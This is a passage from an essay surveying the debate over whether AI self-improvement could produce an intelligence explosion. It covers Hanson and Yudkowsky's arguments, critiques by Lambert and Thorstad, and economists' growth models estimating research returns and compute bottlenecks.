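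A 0.1% chance of $5 billion is indeed worth $5 million on average, five times the $1 million stake. But nothing in the analysis supports even that 0.1%. Half of a set of models may predict explosive growth, but that share depends on which models someone chose to write down. The record of real ventures is a better guide, and very few million-dollar investments have ever returned billions. Hanson added that few nations or species ever grow a thousandfold, and that the lack of any sign of alien civilisations suggests explosive growth is rare elsewhere too.

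Yudkowsky agreed that the vast majority of AIs would not take off, but pointed out that Microsoft and Google had, so no universal law of diminishing returns prevents it. He also saw no reason for a single mind to suffer from the poor incentives, unwieldy organisations, regulation and taxes that slow firms down. Hanson replied that he had never denied that some things explode. He thought a mind would face diminishing returns for the more basic reason that anyone looking for improvements takes the easiest ones first.

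The growth of AI companies has since become a striking example for Yudkowsky's side. According to *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, OpenAI's revenue grew by around 200–300% in 2025 and Anthropic's by around 800%. In 2026 Anthropic tripled its revenue in one quarter, a pace that would increase it about 80-fold in a year. Growth above 100% had been almost unheard of in companies with revenues of several billion dollars, so a forecast based on earlier software firms would have been far too low.

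Fast-growing sales do not show that AI is improving itself, though. In a 2016 comment on Muehlhauser's post, the writer J Storrs Hall described how an influx of money and talent could drive rapid growth. He expected people to put both into AI once they saw it working, as they had with aviation after the Wright brothers' demonstrations in Paris. Better results would then attract more money. This loop depends on investors and customers, so it fits Hanson's account of growth at least as well as Yudkowsky's.

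### "What Core Argument?"

Six days after the hockey-stick post, Hanson complained that people kept asking him to return to Yudkowsky's core argument and that there was not much to it. In *What Core Argument?*, he took the claim to be that a single AI could go from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world in about a week. He guessed this meant sixty doublings of its capability, or one every 2.8 hours. Few AI researchers or growth economists would predict anything like it.

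Hanson found three arguments for the claim and thought each too weak. Yudkowsky compared AI with the origin of life and of human minds, but Hanson saw no reason to think those were the right comparisons. Yudkowsky also got runaway growth from his equations by choosing two things that speed each other up and leaving out the rest. Hanson wrote that a real explosion would require this loop to be "much stronger than contrary muting effects". Finally, Yudkowsky argued from the sizes of chimpanzee and human brains that designing better minds had not yet met diminishing returns, an argument Hanson said he had yet to understand.

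Yudkowsky corrected the timescale. He expected people to spend some years bringing an AI to a critical point. It would then improve by a factor of a hundred to a million before it could build machines at the molecular scale, and by more after that. He also accepted that designing better minds must eventually meet diminishing returns, but he claimed that this had not happened by the human level and would not happen for some time beyond it, because the human level is not special. This position is more modest than the one Hanson attacked. It still requires a large supply of improvements that an AI can find quickly, and Yudkowsky offered only the visible flaws in human thinking as evidence for that supply.

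In 2023 Hanson listed the assumptions he found unlikely, writing that very uneven advances in technology, technologies that improve abilities broadly, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long are each quite rare. A reader quoted this in a discussion of *What are reasonable AI fears* and objected that the first two tend to go together, since an AI able to improve itself would make fast, uneven progress. If three independent conditions each had a 10% chance, the chance of all three holding would be 0.1%, but if the first guaranteed the second, it would be 1%. An explosion shared by many projects would not need the secrecy.

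### Self-improvement with losses

Lambert, who trains language models, accepts that they are becoming central to AI development. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), also on Interconnects, he argued that a recursive explosion assumes that models keep producing better models, that each generation brings a bigger improvement than the last, and that the process does not lose efficiency as it continues. He expected friction to make all three assumptions fail, so that in hindsight progress would look more like a straight line than an exponential curve.

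One source of friction is that AI agents work best with a single number to improve, such as a model's error rate on a test. The best researchers make many ideas work together, which is harder to score. PostTrainBench tests how well an AI system can improve an existing open model with further training. Lambert expected its scores to become misleading quickly, because over 90% of the challenge in such work lies in the last 1–3% of performance.

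Scores did rise quickly. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Jack Clark, reported a best result of 9.9% in September 2025, 23.2% in March 2026 and 44.7% in August. The August result came from Locus, Intology's system built around Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Without Locus, Claude Opus 5 scored 34.1%. With more computing power, Locus trained models that together outperformed the small model Qwen3-1.7B as released by its human developers. AI can now do a kind of work that once needed specialists. But each of these tasks came with a score to aim at, so the results do not test Lambert's claim about juggling many goals in a leading model.

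His next concern was the number of agents. A researcher gains a lot from directing three or four, and some people can use thirty or forty, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Similar agents also tend to have similar ideas. Lambert cited Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If a share p of a job can go n times faster and the rest cannot speed up, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

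1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

When p is 90%, ten agents make the job about 5 times faster, a thousand make it 9.9 times faster, and no number of agents can make it 10 times faster.

Believers expect agents to take over the remaining 10% as well. FAI's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicts that each leading laboratory's effective workforce will grow from a few thousand to tens and then hundreds of thousands, and that the AI workers will become more capable each month. The gain in capability matters more than the gain in numbers. Yudkowsky himself argued in 2008 that ten thousand researchers cannot do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years. His case relied instead on faster or better-designed minds. Amdahl's law limits such minds too, but only through work they cannot speed up, such as waiting for a long experiment.

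The Stanford economist Charles I. Jones (2026) applies similar reasoning to the whole economy in *AI与我们的经济未来* ("AI and our economic future"), which compares the economy to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. The weak links are tasks that people still do while machines rapidly improve at others. They delay the effects of AI but don't prevent them. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Jones thinks annual growth might exceed 5% if AI eventually automates nearly all of these tasks. That would be a historic change, but at 5% a year incomes would still take about 14 years to double. Jones went to work for Anthropic after finishing the paper.

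Lambert's last source of friction was control over resources. Managers decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of computing power, and he doubted that they would hand it to AI agents. In his 2025 post on Interconnects, he suggested watching how companies divide their chips, because they would make serving customers a much lower priority if slightly more research computing brought extremely rapid progress. The introduction to Naam (2026), *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, reports that OpenAI's Noam Brown described AI that can do AI research as the company's top priority, above making models that sell. This is some evidence against Lambert's expectation, though a stated priority doesn't show how OpenAI divides its chips.

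### The complexity brake

In both posts Lambert drew on Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, who argued that science faces a "complexity brake", meaning that the closer scientists come to understanding intelligence, the harder further progress becomes. The summary that Interconnects quotes supports this with the number of patents per thousand people, which peaked between 1850 and 1900 and then declined. This is weak evidence, because a patent count doesn't measure how valuable each invention is, and the total can rise while the number per person falls.

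Allen's argument assumes that better AI requires a better understanding of intelligence. Deep learning has made this doubtful, because engineers have improved neural networks enormously by training them with more data and computing power, without being able to explain most of what happens inside them. Lambert avoids this assumption in his version of the brake, arguing that the more layers a system has, the less difference a change makes. GPT-4, for example, answered every question with a single network, whereas ChatGPT later relied on search, memory and running code as well. A believer in recursive optimisation can answer that an AI could keep track of a complicated system better than any human team.

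### Thorstad's critique

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts that AI researchers may handle large bodies of knowledge better than people do, but he thinks the main difficulty lies in the problems, not in who works on them. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The easy fish are caught first, and a better angler still has to catch the difficult ones. Even slight declines compound, so if each round of research is 5% less productive than the last, productivity after fifty rounds is about a thirteenth of what it was.

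Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but questions the growth that is supposed to follow. At 2% a year, a thousandfold gain takes almost 350 years. In one of Bostrom's models, the first doubling of intelligence takes 7.5 months, but the AI is a thousand times more intelligent by month 17.9, and the curve heads for infinity at month 18. Thorstad considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, especially because rapid growth often slows. For example, a famous model from 1960 implied that the world's population would become infinite by 2026, but in 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

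Thorstad finds the evidence for sustained growth weak. Chalmers had argued that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His example was Alan Turing, who was only fairly slightly more intelligent than an average person but could design a computer, while the average person could design nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that one case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, is weak evidence about the hundredth round of improvement. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was and still unable to design a computer.

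Bostrom described an AI's rate of improvement as the effort that goes into improving it divided by the difficulty of the next improvement, and gave reasons to expect the difficulty to stay low. One was that an AI could absorb the Library of Congress. Thorstad accepts that such gains are plausible but doubts that they would continue for long, because an AI would learn much less from reading the library a second time.

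Thorstad's argument that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power is less convincing. He cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains. But whether the gains look linear depends on the scale used to measure them. In chess, every 400 extra rating points multiply a player's expected odds by about ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Thorstad invited his opponents to find a measure of ability that grows exponentially, and the length of the tasks AI can complete has since become a candidate.

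Defenders of an intelligence explosion can accept diminishing returns, and Thorstad acknowledges that some already include them in their models. If research becomes 5% less productive each round while the AI doing it becomes 10% more capable, progress still speeds up. Growth also does not have to be unbounded to count as an explosion. Thorstad's demand for evidence that growth would last is still reasonable, but showing that returns diminish does not rule out an explosion without an estimate of how steeply they diminish.

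The technology writer Ramez Naam estimates that AI's self-improvement loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He expects AI to keep improving faster than nearly any other technology, but sees no evidence of a sudden explosion soon. He also warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, that he could be doing the same, and that estimates like his need better data.

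## The view that the feedback loop is real and its strength must be measured

A third group of researchers, many of them economists, accepts that AI can speed up AI research and asks whether the effect is strong enough to sustain itself. They study the loop that interested Yudkowsky, using the kind of growth model that Hanson trusts. Most of their work concerns the software intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms alone drive accelerating, recursive improvement while the stock of chips stays fixed. They focus on software because its loop is the fastest. If that loop can sustain itself without new chips, it should be even stronger with them.

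### The simplest model

Let S be software efficiency, meaning how much AI work a given stock of chips can do. Let I be all the research effort that has gone into software so far. With both starting at 1, the model assumes that

S = I^r

where r is the returns to research, the number of times S doubles when I doubles. If r is 2, doubling the cumulative effort makes software four times as efficient. If r is 0.5, researchers must quadruple the cumulative effort to double efficiency.

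While people do the research, I grows as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, S sets the pace, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. In suitable units,

dI/dt = S

This is a special case of Yudkowsky's dy/dt = f(y). Each doubling of S needs 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last, but twice as many AI researchers share the work, so it takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. In the table, the first doubling takes 6 months.

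| r | Length of each doubling, in months | Time to a roughly thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6, 4.2, 3.0, 2.1, 1.5 … | 20 months |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 … | 5 years |
| 0.5 | 6, 12, 24, 48, 96 … | About 510 years |

With r at 2, an endless series of doublings would take about 20 months in total. Each doubling needs 41% more research effort than the last, but the number of researchers grows faster than that.

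A value below 1 doesn't guarantee slow progress either. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out that a company with enough chips to train a leading model could also run a huge number of copies of it. By the time AI can do all AI research, those copies might do the work of millions of top researchers. Forethought estimated that software efficiency was doubling about every six months. With that much extra research, it might double in a month or two even before the loop adds anything. If the first doubling took one month and r were 0.7, each later doubling would take 35% longer than the one before, but software would still become about 30 times more efficient within a year.

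### Estimating r

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the research, because the model applies to human research too. If software efficiency and cumulative effort both grow at steady rates, r is the first rate divided by the second. The research group Epoch AI estimated r for several fields, measuring effort by the number of researchers. Forethought reports a central estimate of 1.4 for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best plan under fixed constraints), 1.6 for systems that learn by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

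Forethought then adjusted these figures, which leave out entirely new abilities and the improvements that developers make after a model's main training. It judged that correcting for each omission might double r, which led to a best guess of 1 to 4. It then lowered the guess to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers got more computing power every year and AI researchers in a software explosion would not. These adjustments are reasonable, but they are judgements, and they are large enough to move r across the threshold in either direction.

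Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite central estimates of r from 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. The group includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. By their calculation, if r stayed in this range after full automation and nothing else held research back, AI progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months.

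Other data give different values of r. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) assumes that research effort at leading companies has tripled each year, because staff and chips have both grown at about that rate. It also lists several published estimates of how fast software efficiency grows. Dividing the logarithm of each estimate by the logarithm of 3 gives a value of r.

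| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied r | Each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training, small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 | More than three times as long |
| Main training, leading models | 2.5 times | 0.8 | 15% longer |
| Main training, an earlier estimate | 3 times | 1.0 | The same |
| All software, lower estimate | 3.5 times | 1.1 | 8% shorter |
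| All software, higher estimate | 10 times | 2.1 | 30% shorter |

Cunningham and colleagues use the middle row, which puts r exactly at the threshold. The estimates that cover all software are closer to what the model needs, but their values of r differ by almost a factor of two.

The value of r must eventually fall, because a fixed stock of chips can do only so much. Forethought doubts that the first AI able to automate research will be close to that limit. Training it will probably have taken far more computation than a human brain performs by adulthood, which suggests that much more efficient learning is possible. If so, r could stay above 1 long enough for very large gains.

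### Computing power for experiments

The simplest model treats research as pure thought. In reality AI researchers also test their ideas, which takes computing power. To combine the two, economists use a constant-elasticity production function:

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is research output, K is computing power for experiments, L is research labour, and γ is the weight on computing power. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour can replace computing power. When σ is 1, the formula becomes F = K^γ × L^(1−γ).

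Suppose σ is 0.5 and the two weights are equal. Then ρ is −1, and

F = 1/(0.5/K + 0.5/L)

If K and L both start at 1, F also starts at 1. If K stays at 1 and L grows as AI researchers are added, the term 0.5/L shrinks towards zero and F approaches 2. Unlimited labour can at most double research output, because the researchers spend their time waiting for experiments. The next table shows how much the result depends on σ, again with equal weights and fixed computing power.

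| Research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.33 | 1.40 | 1.41 | 1.47 |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 6.0 | 10 | 35 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 32 | No limit | No limit |

Any value of σ below 1 puts a ceiling on research output, but the ceiling may be high. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson of Forethought considers a case where σ is about 0.83 and unlimited AI labour would make software progress about 30 times faster. Progress could not accelerate beyond that pace, but while it lasted, a year of today's software progress would take about 12 days.

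When σ is 1, there is no ceiling, but the loop is weaker because labour supplies only part of the research. The threshold for r rises from 1 to 1/(1 − γ), where 1 − γ is labour's weight. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing AI models. If labour's weight is also a third, r must exceed 3, well above the estimates of 1.2 to 1.9. An explosion that looks likely when research needs only labour can therefore disappear once the model includes experiments, even if labour can partly replace them.

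### Two opposite estimates of σ

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the choices of AI companies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). If a company can easily replace one input with another, it should buy much more of whichever becomes cheaper. They compared research computing per employee with wages relative to the price of computing, using 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from various years between 2014 and 2024.

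Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies used far more of it per employee. This gave a σ of 2.58. At that value, labour could easily replace computing power, and a software explosion would depend mainly on r.

But the experiments have also grown. A company may have to test an idea in a model nearly as large as the leading ones to find out whether it will work in them, and leading models need more computation each year. Whitfill and Wu's second version therefore counts how many near-leading experiments a company can afford. These experiments became more expensive relative to wages, yet companies devoted a growing share of their spending to computing, as they would if they could not do without the experiments. This version gave a σ of −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean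 that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

Neither estimate is reliable. The staff figures include people who do no research, and the wage data come partly from job advertisements. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct data on research computing. They took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. Using a single ratio keeps the number of near-leading experiments constant, although the second version is supposed to measure how companies changed it. It also puts training computation on both sides of the equation, so much of the close fit comes from the method.

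Which of the two versions is right depends on whether small experiments can replace large ones. Forethought notes that better software reduces the computing power experiments need. If a model the size of GPT-3 could be trained on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that size. OpenAI also predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. However, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) found that the improvements that help large models most also take the most computation to discover and check.

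Efficiency has improved faster in leading models than in small ones, which supports the same conclusion as Josephson's result. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation. Companies may have looked for methods that work at large scale because they expected to have more chips each year. If their supply stopped growing, they or their AI systems might look for methods that make better use of small training runs. This can't be ruled out from the historical record, because leading companies have never had to work for long with a fixed supply.

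### Research tasks that AI cannot do

Models of this kind usually treat a large number of weak AI researchers as equal to a smaller number of strong ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

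Tadepalli divides research into many tasks and tracks two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with each unit of computing power. If only efficiency improves, the remaining human tasks eventually limit the pace of research. Improving capability alone spreads a fixed number of chips over more and more tasks, leaving less computing power for each. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough.

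The model gives a formula for the delay that human tasks cause. If AI can do a share a of the tasks, and s is how easily one task can substitute for another, unlimited AI labour multiplies research output by at most

(1 − a)^(−1/(1 − s))

If tasks cannot substitute for one another at all (s = 0), AI that can do 90% of them raises output at most tenfold, the same limit as in Lambert's use of Amdahl's law. A modest ability to work around the missing tasks raises that limit substantially, to about 370-fold with Tadepalli's value of 0.61 for s.

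An explosion requires the returns for capability and the returns for efficiency to both exceed 1. Tadepalli used the growing length of tasks that AI can complete to estimate the returns for capability at 3.45 (range 0.60 to 8.22), and he estimated the returns for efficiency at 1.07 (range 0.45 to 2.52). When he varied all the inputs within their uncertainty, an explosion occurred in 49% of simulations. It occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

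The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training, so the 49% is not the probability of an explosion in the real world. The more useful result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of simulations. Better data on how fast efficiency is growing would reduce the uncertainty more than better data on everything else in the model combined.

### How strong the loop is now

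Cunningham and colleagues study the current feedback loop, in which people still do much of the work. More efficient algorithms produce a more capable AI, which adds to research effort, which produces more efficient algorithms. The strength of the loop is the product of these three effects, and progress can accelerate by itself when that product exceeds 1.

The calculation sets r, the effect of research effort on algorithms, at 1 and measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many tests. A 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points to this score. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point increases research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

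Anthropic's models provide a comparison. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Compounded over 16 points, that is a gain of about 9% per point, which gives the loop a strength of about 0.6. To reach 15% per point, the engineers would have had to become more than nine times as productive.

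Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated the gain. If Claude had only doubled their productivity, the figure would be 4% per point, and the loop would have to become three to four times stronger to sustain itself, which is fairly close to Naam's estimate of five to ten times. But these figures are averages over more than a year, and recent models probably help researchers more per point than earlier ones. The loop could therefore be below the threshold on average but closer to it now.

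Even if the loop crossed the threshold, it might not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will improve some parts of the process much more than others. If a company's computing costs come equally from two steps and AI can improve only one of them, making that step free would only halve the total. Other parts can improve only up to a natural limit. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

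Acceleration may also be confined to certain abilities. It is easy to check whether a program runs faster, so AI can learn to speed up programs very well, and this may be enough to keep algorithms improving even if AI gets little better at work where success is harder to judge. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would probably spread to mathematics and software in general, but would be a much smaller event than the explosion Yudkowsky described.

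### Data and money

Whether a narrow acceleration becomes a broad one depends partly on data. In mathematics and programming, AI can produce its own training material by trying many answers and keeping the ones that pass a check. Other fields have fewer quick checks. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes the disagreement over whether data will be a bottleneck. Davidson expects AI researchers to find learning methods that need far less data, since human learning shows that such methods exist. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, with a tiny fraction of the data that Waymo used to train its cars.

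Tom Reed, a former researcher at the governance institute GovAI, replies that much of the necessary data doesn't exist yet. Skills such as choosing promising research directions or running a huge computing cluster depend on experience that nobody has written down. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work aloud, he would expect months of recording, a failed first attempt and then more recording. He thinks such delays would stretch the process over several more years. Chan and colleagues give a reason to expect less delay in AI research itself, where AI agents can quickly test whether a change helps. They expect fields such as biology to depend more on slow and costly feedback from the real world.

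Money can relax some of these limits. More capable AI brings in more revenue and investment, which pay for the chips and data used to make AI more capable still. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the strengths of these economic loops add to that of the software loop. If the software loop has a strength of 0.6, the others need to supply just over 0.4. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates a case in which AI does all software research but only 5% of research in other sectors. In that simulation, growth headed for infinity within six years. This supports Hanson's view that growth comes from many loops at once, but also shows how those loops might together produce an explosion that none could produce alone.

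Financing also limits the loop. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies pay for most of their spending with outside investment, so the loop depends on investors' expectations as well as on AI revenue. Spending on AI also cannot grow faster than the whole economy for long. Local opposition is another limit, and stopped at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

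A software explosion would have to happen without growth in the supply of chips. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) assumes that half of recent AI progress came from better software and half from more computing power. If the supply of chips stopped growing, software would have to improve twice as fast just to keep AI progress at its recent pace.

### The time round the loop

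Most of these models leave out the generation time, the delay before one improvement can help with the next. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains why the delay matters so much.

If each round of improvement takes a month, only 12 rounds fit into a year. Each produces a finite gain, so the total gain is finite, even if every round squares the AI's ability. Growth can diverge, meaning that it reaches infinity by a fixed date, only if infinitely many rounds fit into the time before that date, so the rounds must shrink fast enough. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a month and so on take no more than two months in total, however many there are. If they instead last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a month and so on, their total length eventually exceeds any limit, so growth cannot diverge. When the rounds shrink fast enough, ability can diverge even if each one adds only the same small amount.

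Training is the longest step for many improvements, and Chan and colleagues report that a run can take three months or more. Forethought suggested that AI could shorten training. If training became 30 times more efficient, developers could use part of the gain to finish in a third of the time and the rest to train a system with ten times as much effective computing power. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* accepts that rounds of improvement may become much shorter but considers it very unlikely that their length could approach zero. Small changes to the software around a model take seconds, but they improve only a small part of what makes AI good at research.

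Imagine that the first round takes 13 weeks, each later round is 10% shorter, and each makes the AI 10% more capable. Without a minimum length, infinitely many rounds would fit into two and a half years. If no round can take less than a week, the AI reaches that minimum after a little over two years. From then on, its ability grows at an ordinary exponential rate of 10% a week, which is still a 140-fold gain every year.

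The generation time also limits what researchers can learn from the growth rate. To forecast growth, they need to know how long each round takes and how much shorter it can become. Suppose ability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the monthly rate keeps rising by ten points, ability will never become infinite, even though the simplest model would suggest from those three months that it was about to.

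### Better data and possible experiments

The main weakness of the evidence is that leading AI companies hired more researchers, bought more chips and collected more data in the same years, so their history cannot show how much each contributed. In a software explosion, AI labour would grow enormously while the supply of chips stayed fixed, so estimates of r and σ have to be extrapolated far beyond anything that has happened.

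Companies could improve the estimates by publishing more data. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending between staff, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the last of these, though in July 2026 OpenAI said that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is now growing much faster than before but efficiency is not, r is lower than the earlier figures suggest.

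Experiments could separate the causes directly. Cunningham and colleagues propose that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, then compare their progress. Because this would be expensive, they suggest varying AI labour instead of human labour. Asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both would be cheaper still.

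The managers' answers might be weak evidence about σ. With equal weights and fixed computing power, doubling the number of researchers increases output by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 47% if it is 2.58. Few managers could tell those increases apart. With a hundred times as much labour, output would only double in the first case but rise 35-fold in the second. A company could not hire enough people for such a test, but it could give some teams a hundred times as many AI agents as others while keeping every team's computing budget for experiments the same.

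## Whether an untested abstraction can be trusted about the future

An experiment that gave some research teams far more AI agents than others could show how strong the feedback loop is with today's AI. Forecasters would still have to decide which features of that loop will carry over to much more capable AI, which means choosing an abstraction. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how to choose one before anyone had data on AI research, and many of their other disagreements follow from that.

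### "Test near, apply far"

Hanson also applied the point of his hammer example to comparisons. A hammer and a mask may have similar textures and colours. That similarity is useful for choosing a wall ornament but useless for working out how hard the hammer would be to carry around. So Hanson rejected the charge that comparing AI with farming and industry was a "surface" analogy. He judged the comparison by whether it used the features relevant to growth.

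He thought economists had already found those features. As he understood it, Yudkowsky's scenario involved a largely self-sufficient system whose capacity depends mainly on its knowledge and whose growth suddenly speeds up because of a new feedback loop. Economists had studied growth of that kind for decades. Yudkowsky had worked out most of his ideas about optimisation himself, and few other analysts had applied them.

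In *Test Near, Apply Far*, Hanson turned this preference into a rule that people should test a new idea where evidence is plentiful before using it where evidence is scarce. Companies often asked him whether prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, could forecast the distant future. He said they could, but advised anyone with doubts to test them first on short-term questions, where many results come in quickly and can be compared with other forecasts. Similarly, he thought an astronomer who explains the voids in space by a new kind of matter should first look for some of it nearby.

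Yudkowsky asked which abstraction, tested under the rule before humans existed, would have predicted them. Hanson conceded that some observers might not have had enough evidence to do a decent job. This is a large concession, because self-improving AI could be another such case, but it doesn't make untested ideas any more reliable. Yudkowsky himself wondered whether, on seeing the first molecule that copied itself, he would have foreseen birds and humans or expected it to spread no further than its tidal pool.

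### Several readings of the same record

Testing a theory on past data has another weakness, which Yudkowsky described in *Underconstrained Abstractions*. Several theories may fit the same data equally well but predict different futures. His example was a theory of economic growth in which people produce new ideas by combining old ones. If they combine three at a time, N ideas allow N(N − 1)(N − 2)/6 combinations. Ten ideas give 120, and a thousand give about 166 million. There are soon far more combinations than anyone can explore, so growth depends on how many people are exploring them.

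Growth data can support that last step, but they would equally support any other theory in which there are more ideas than people to pursue them. They are therefore almost no evidence about whether minds work by combining ideas in threes. Yudkowsky doubted even that good ideas were so plentiful, and said his friends in venture capital would laugh at the suggestion.

Moore's Law has the same problem. In the decades before 2008, computing power rose steadily over time, but so did spending on research and factories, and so did the total thought engineers had put into chips. A steady curve fits computing power against any of the three. The three explanations give different predictions only if time and thought stop rising together, for example if engineers began to think a million times faster. The next doubling would then still take 18 months if computing power depends on calendar time, but 47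 seconds if it depends only on engineers' thinking. If it depends on spending, the doubling would take somewhere between the two, depending on how much of the cost is thinking.

In *The Weak Inside View*, Yudkowsky criticised the futurist Ray Kurzweil for extending Moore's Law past the point where $1,000 would buy a billion times the computing power of a human brain. He considered it absurd to treat the trend as depending only on the date. Human engineers had produced it, and he saw no reason for it to keep its pace once much faster minds took over their work. He had no objection to extending it from 2008 to 2015, when the same kind of engineers would still be doing the research.

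This is a good argument against relying on the date alone, but it doesn't establish the figure of 47 seconds. Yudkowsky claimed only that progress would speed up, not by how much or along what curve. He also admitted that he couldn't think of a historical case in which a causal argument like his had conflicted with a long-running trend. Neither method had a track record on the kind of question he and Hanson disagreed about.

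People can also choose comparisons to suit their conclusions. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recounts a later debate between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who expected AI to transform the economy more gradually. Christiano pointed to the steady improvement of chess programs and ships, while Yudkowsky preferred the nuclear bomb and the Wright brothers' aeroplane. The post calls this "reference class tennis" and illustrates it with an imaginary exchange in which one person argues that AI will be slow because its metal case makes it like a turtle, and another replies that it will be fast because it is dangerous, like a tiger.

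Even a forecaster with the right comparison has to choose what to measure. The same post imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, while its rise from 66 to 200 transforms society. The growth rate stays constant, but people who watched only the effects on society would see nothing for years and then a sudden, enormous change.

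### Hanson's model under his own rule

Yudkowsky then asked whether Hanson's own work passed the test. He imagined that the computers of 1970 could run a researcher as capable as a human, at human speed. He asked whether Moore's Law would have continued at the same pace after that, and which well-tested abstraction could be used to answer that question.

Hanson offered his 1998 paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, which he called an early and crude attempt. It used one of the simplest standard models of growth, in which workers become more productive with practice, and Hanson added some assumptions of his own. Yudkowsky objected that the paper never considered minds faster than human ones. Its machine workers became cheaper as computers improved, but they could not speed up that improvement. Yudkowsky also asked how many assumptions could be added to a tested model before it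 became an untested one, and said his own account of researchers running on their own chips needed fewer.

Hanson did not set a limit, but explained that the simplest economic models use one number for labour, which combines the number of workers with their hours, their training and how fast they think. Yudkowsky replied that extra researchers are a poor substitute for extra time, because each generation of scientists picks out the best ideas of the last and builds on them.

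He then gave a stronger argument. If someone who runs artificial researchers gets computers a hundred times faster, they can run the same researchers at a hundred times the speed, run a hundred times as many, or do some of both. They will pick whatever produces the fastest progress, so the benefit must be at least as great as that of speed alone. Hanson accepted that a model could reasonably treat the speed of researchers separately from their number.

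Yudkowsky made the stronger argument in this exchange. Economists knew the parts of Hanson's model, but nobody had tested the model on artificial researchers, because there were none. Yudkowsky's argument also had a gap, because thinking a hundred times faster is like having a hundred times as long only if experiments and factories also speed up. Whether they would was one of the points in dispute.

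The economists who now estimate r and σ have taken a middle course by adding AI researchers to standard growth models. Readers can see which number each forecast depends on and look for a better estimate. This comes close to what Hanson wanted, which was for other people to try to find where an abstraction fails before anyone trusts it. He never asked for proof that it would hold in the future.

### Can anyone measure optimisation power?

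Testing Yudkowsky's own abstraction would require some way to measure it. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky explained that counting bits requires a baseline as well as a ranking of outcomes. The baseline gives the probability of each outcome if no optimisation takes place. The power of the process is then

bits = −log₂(baseline probability of an outcome at least this good)

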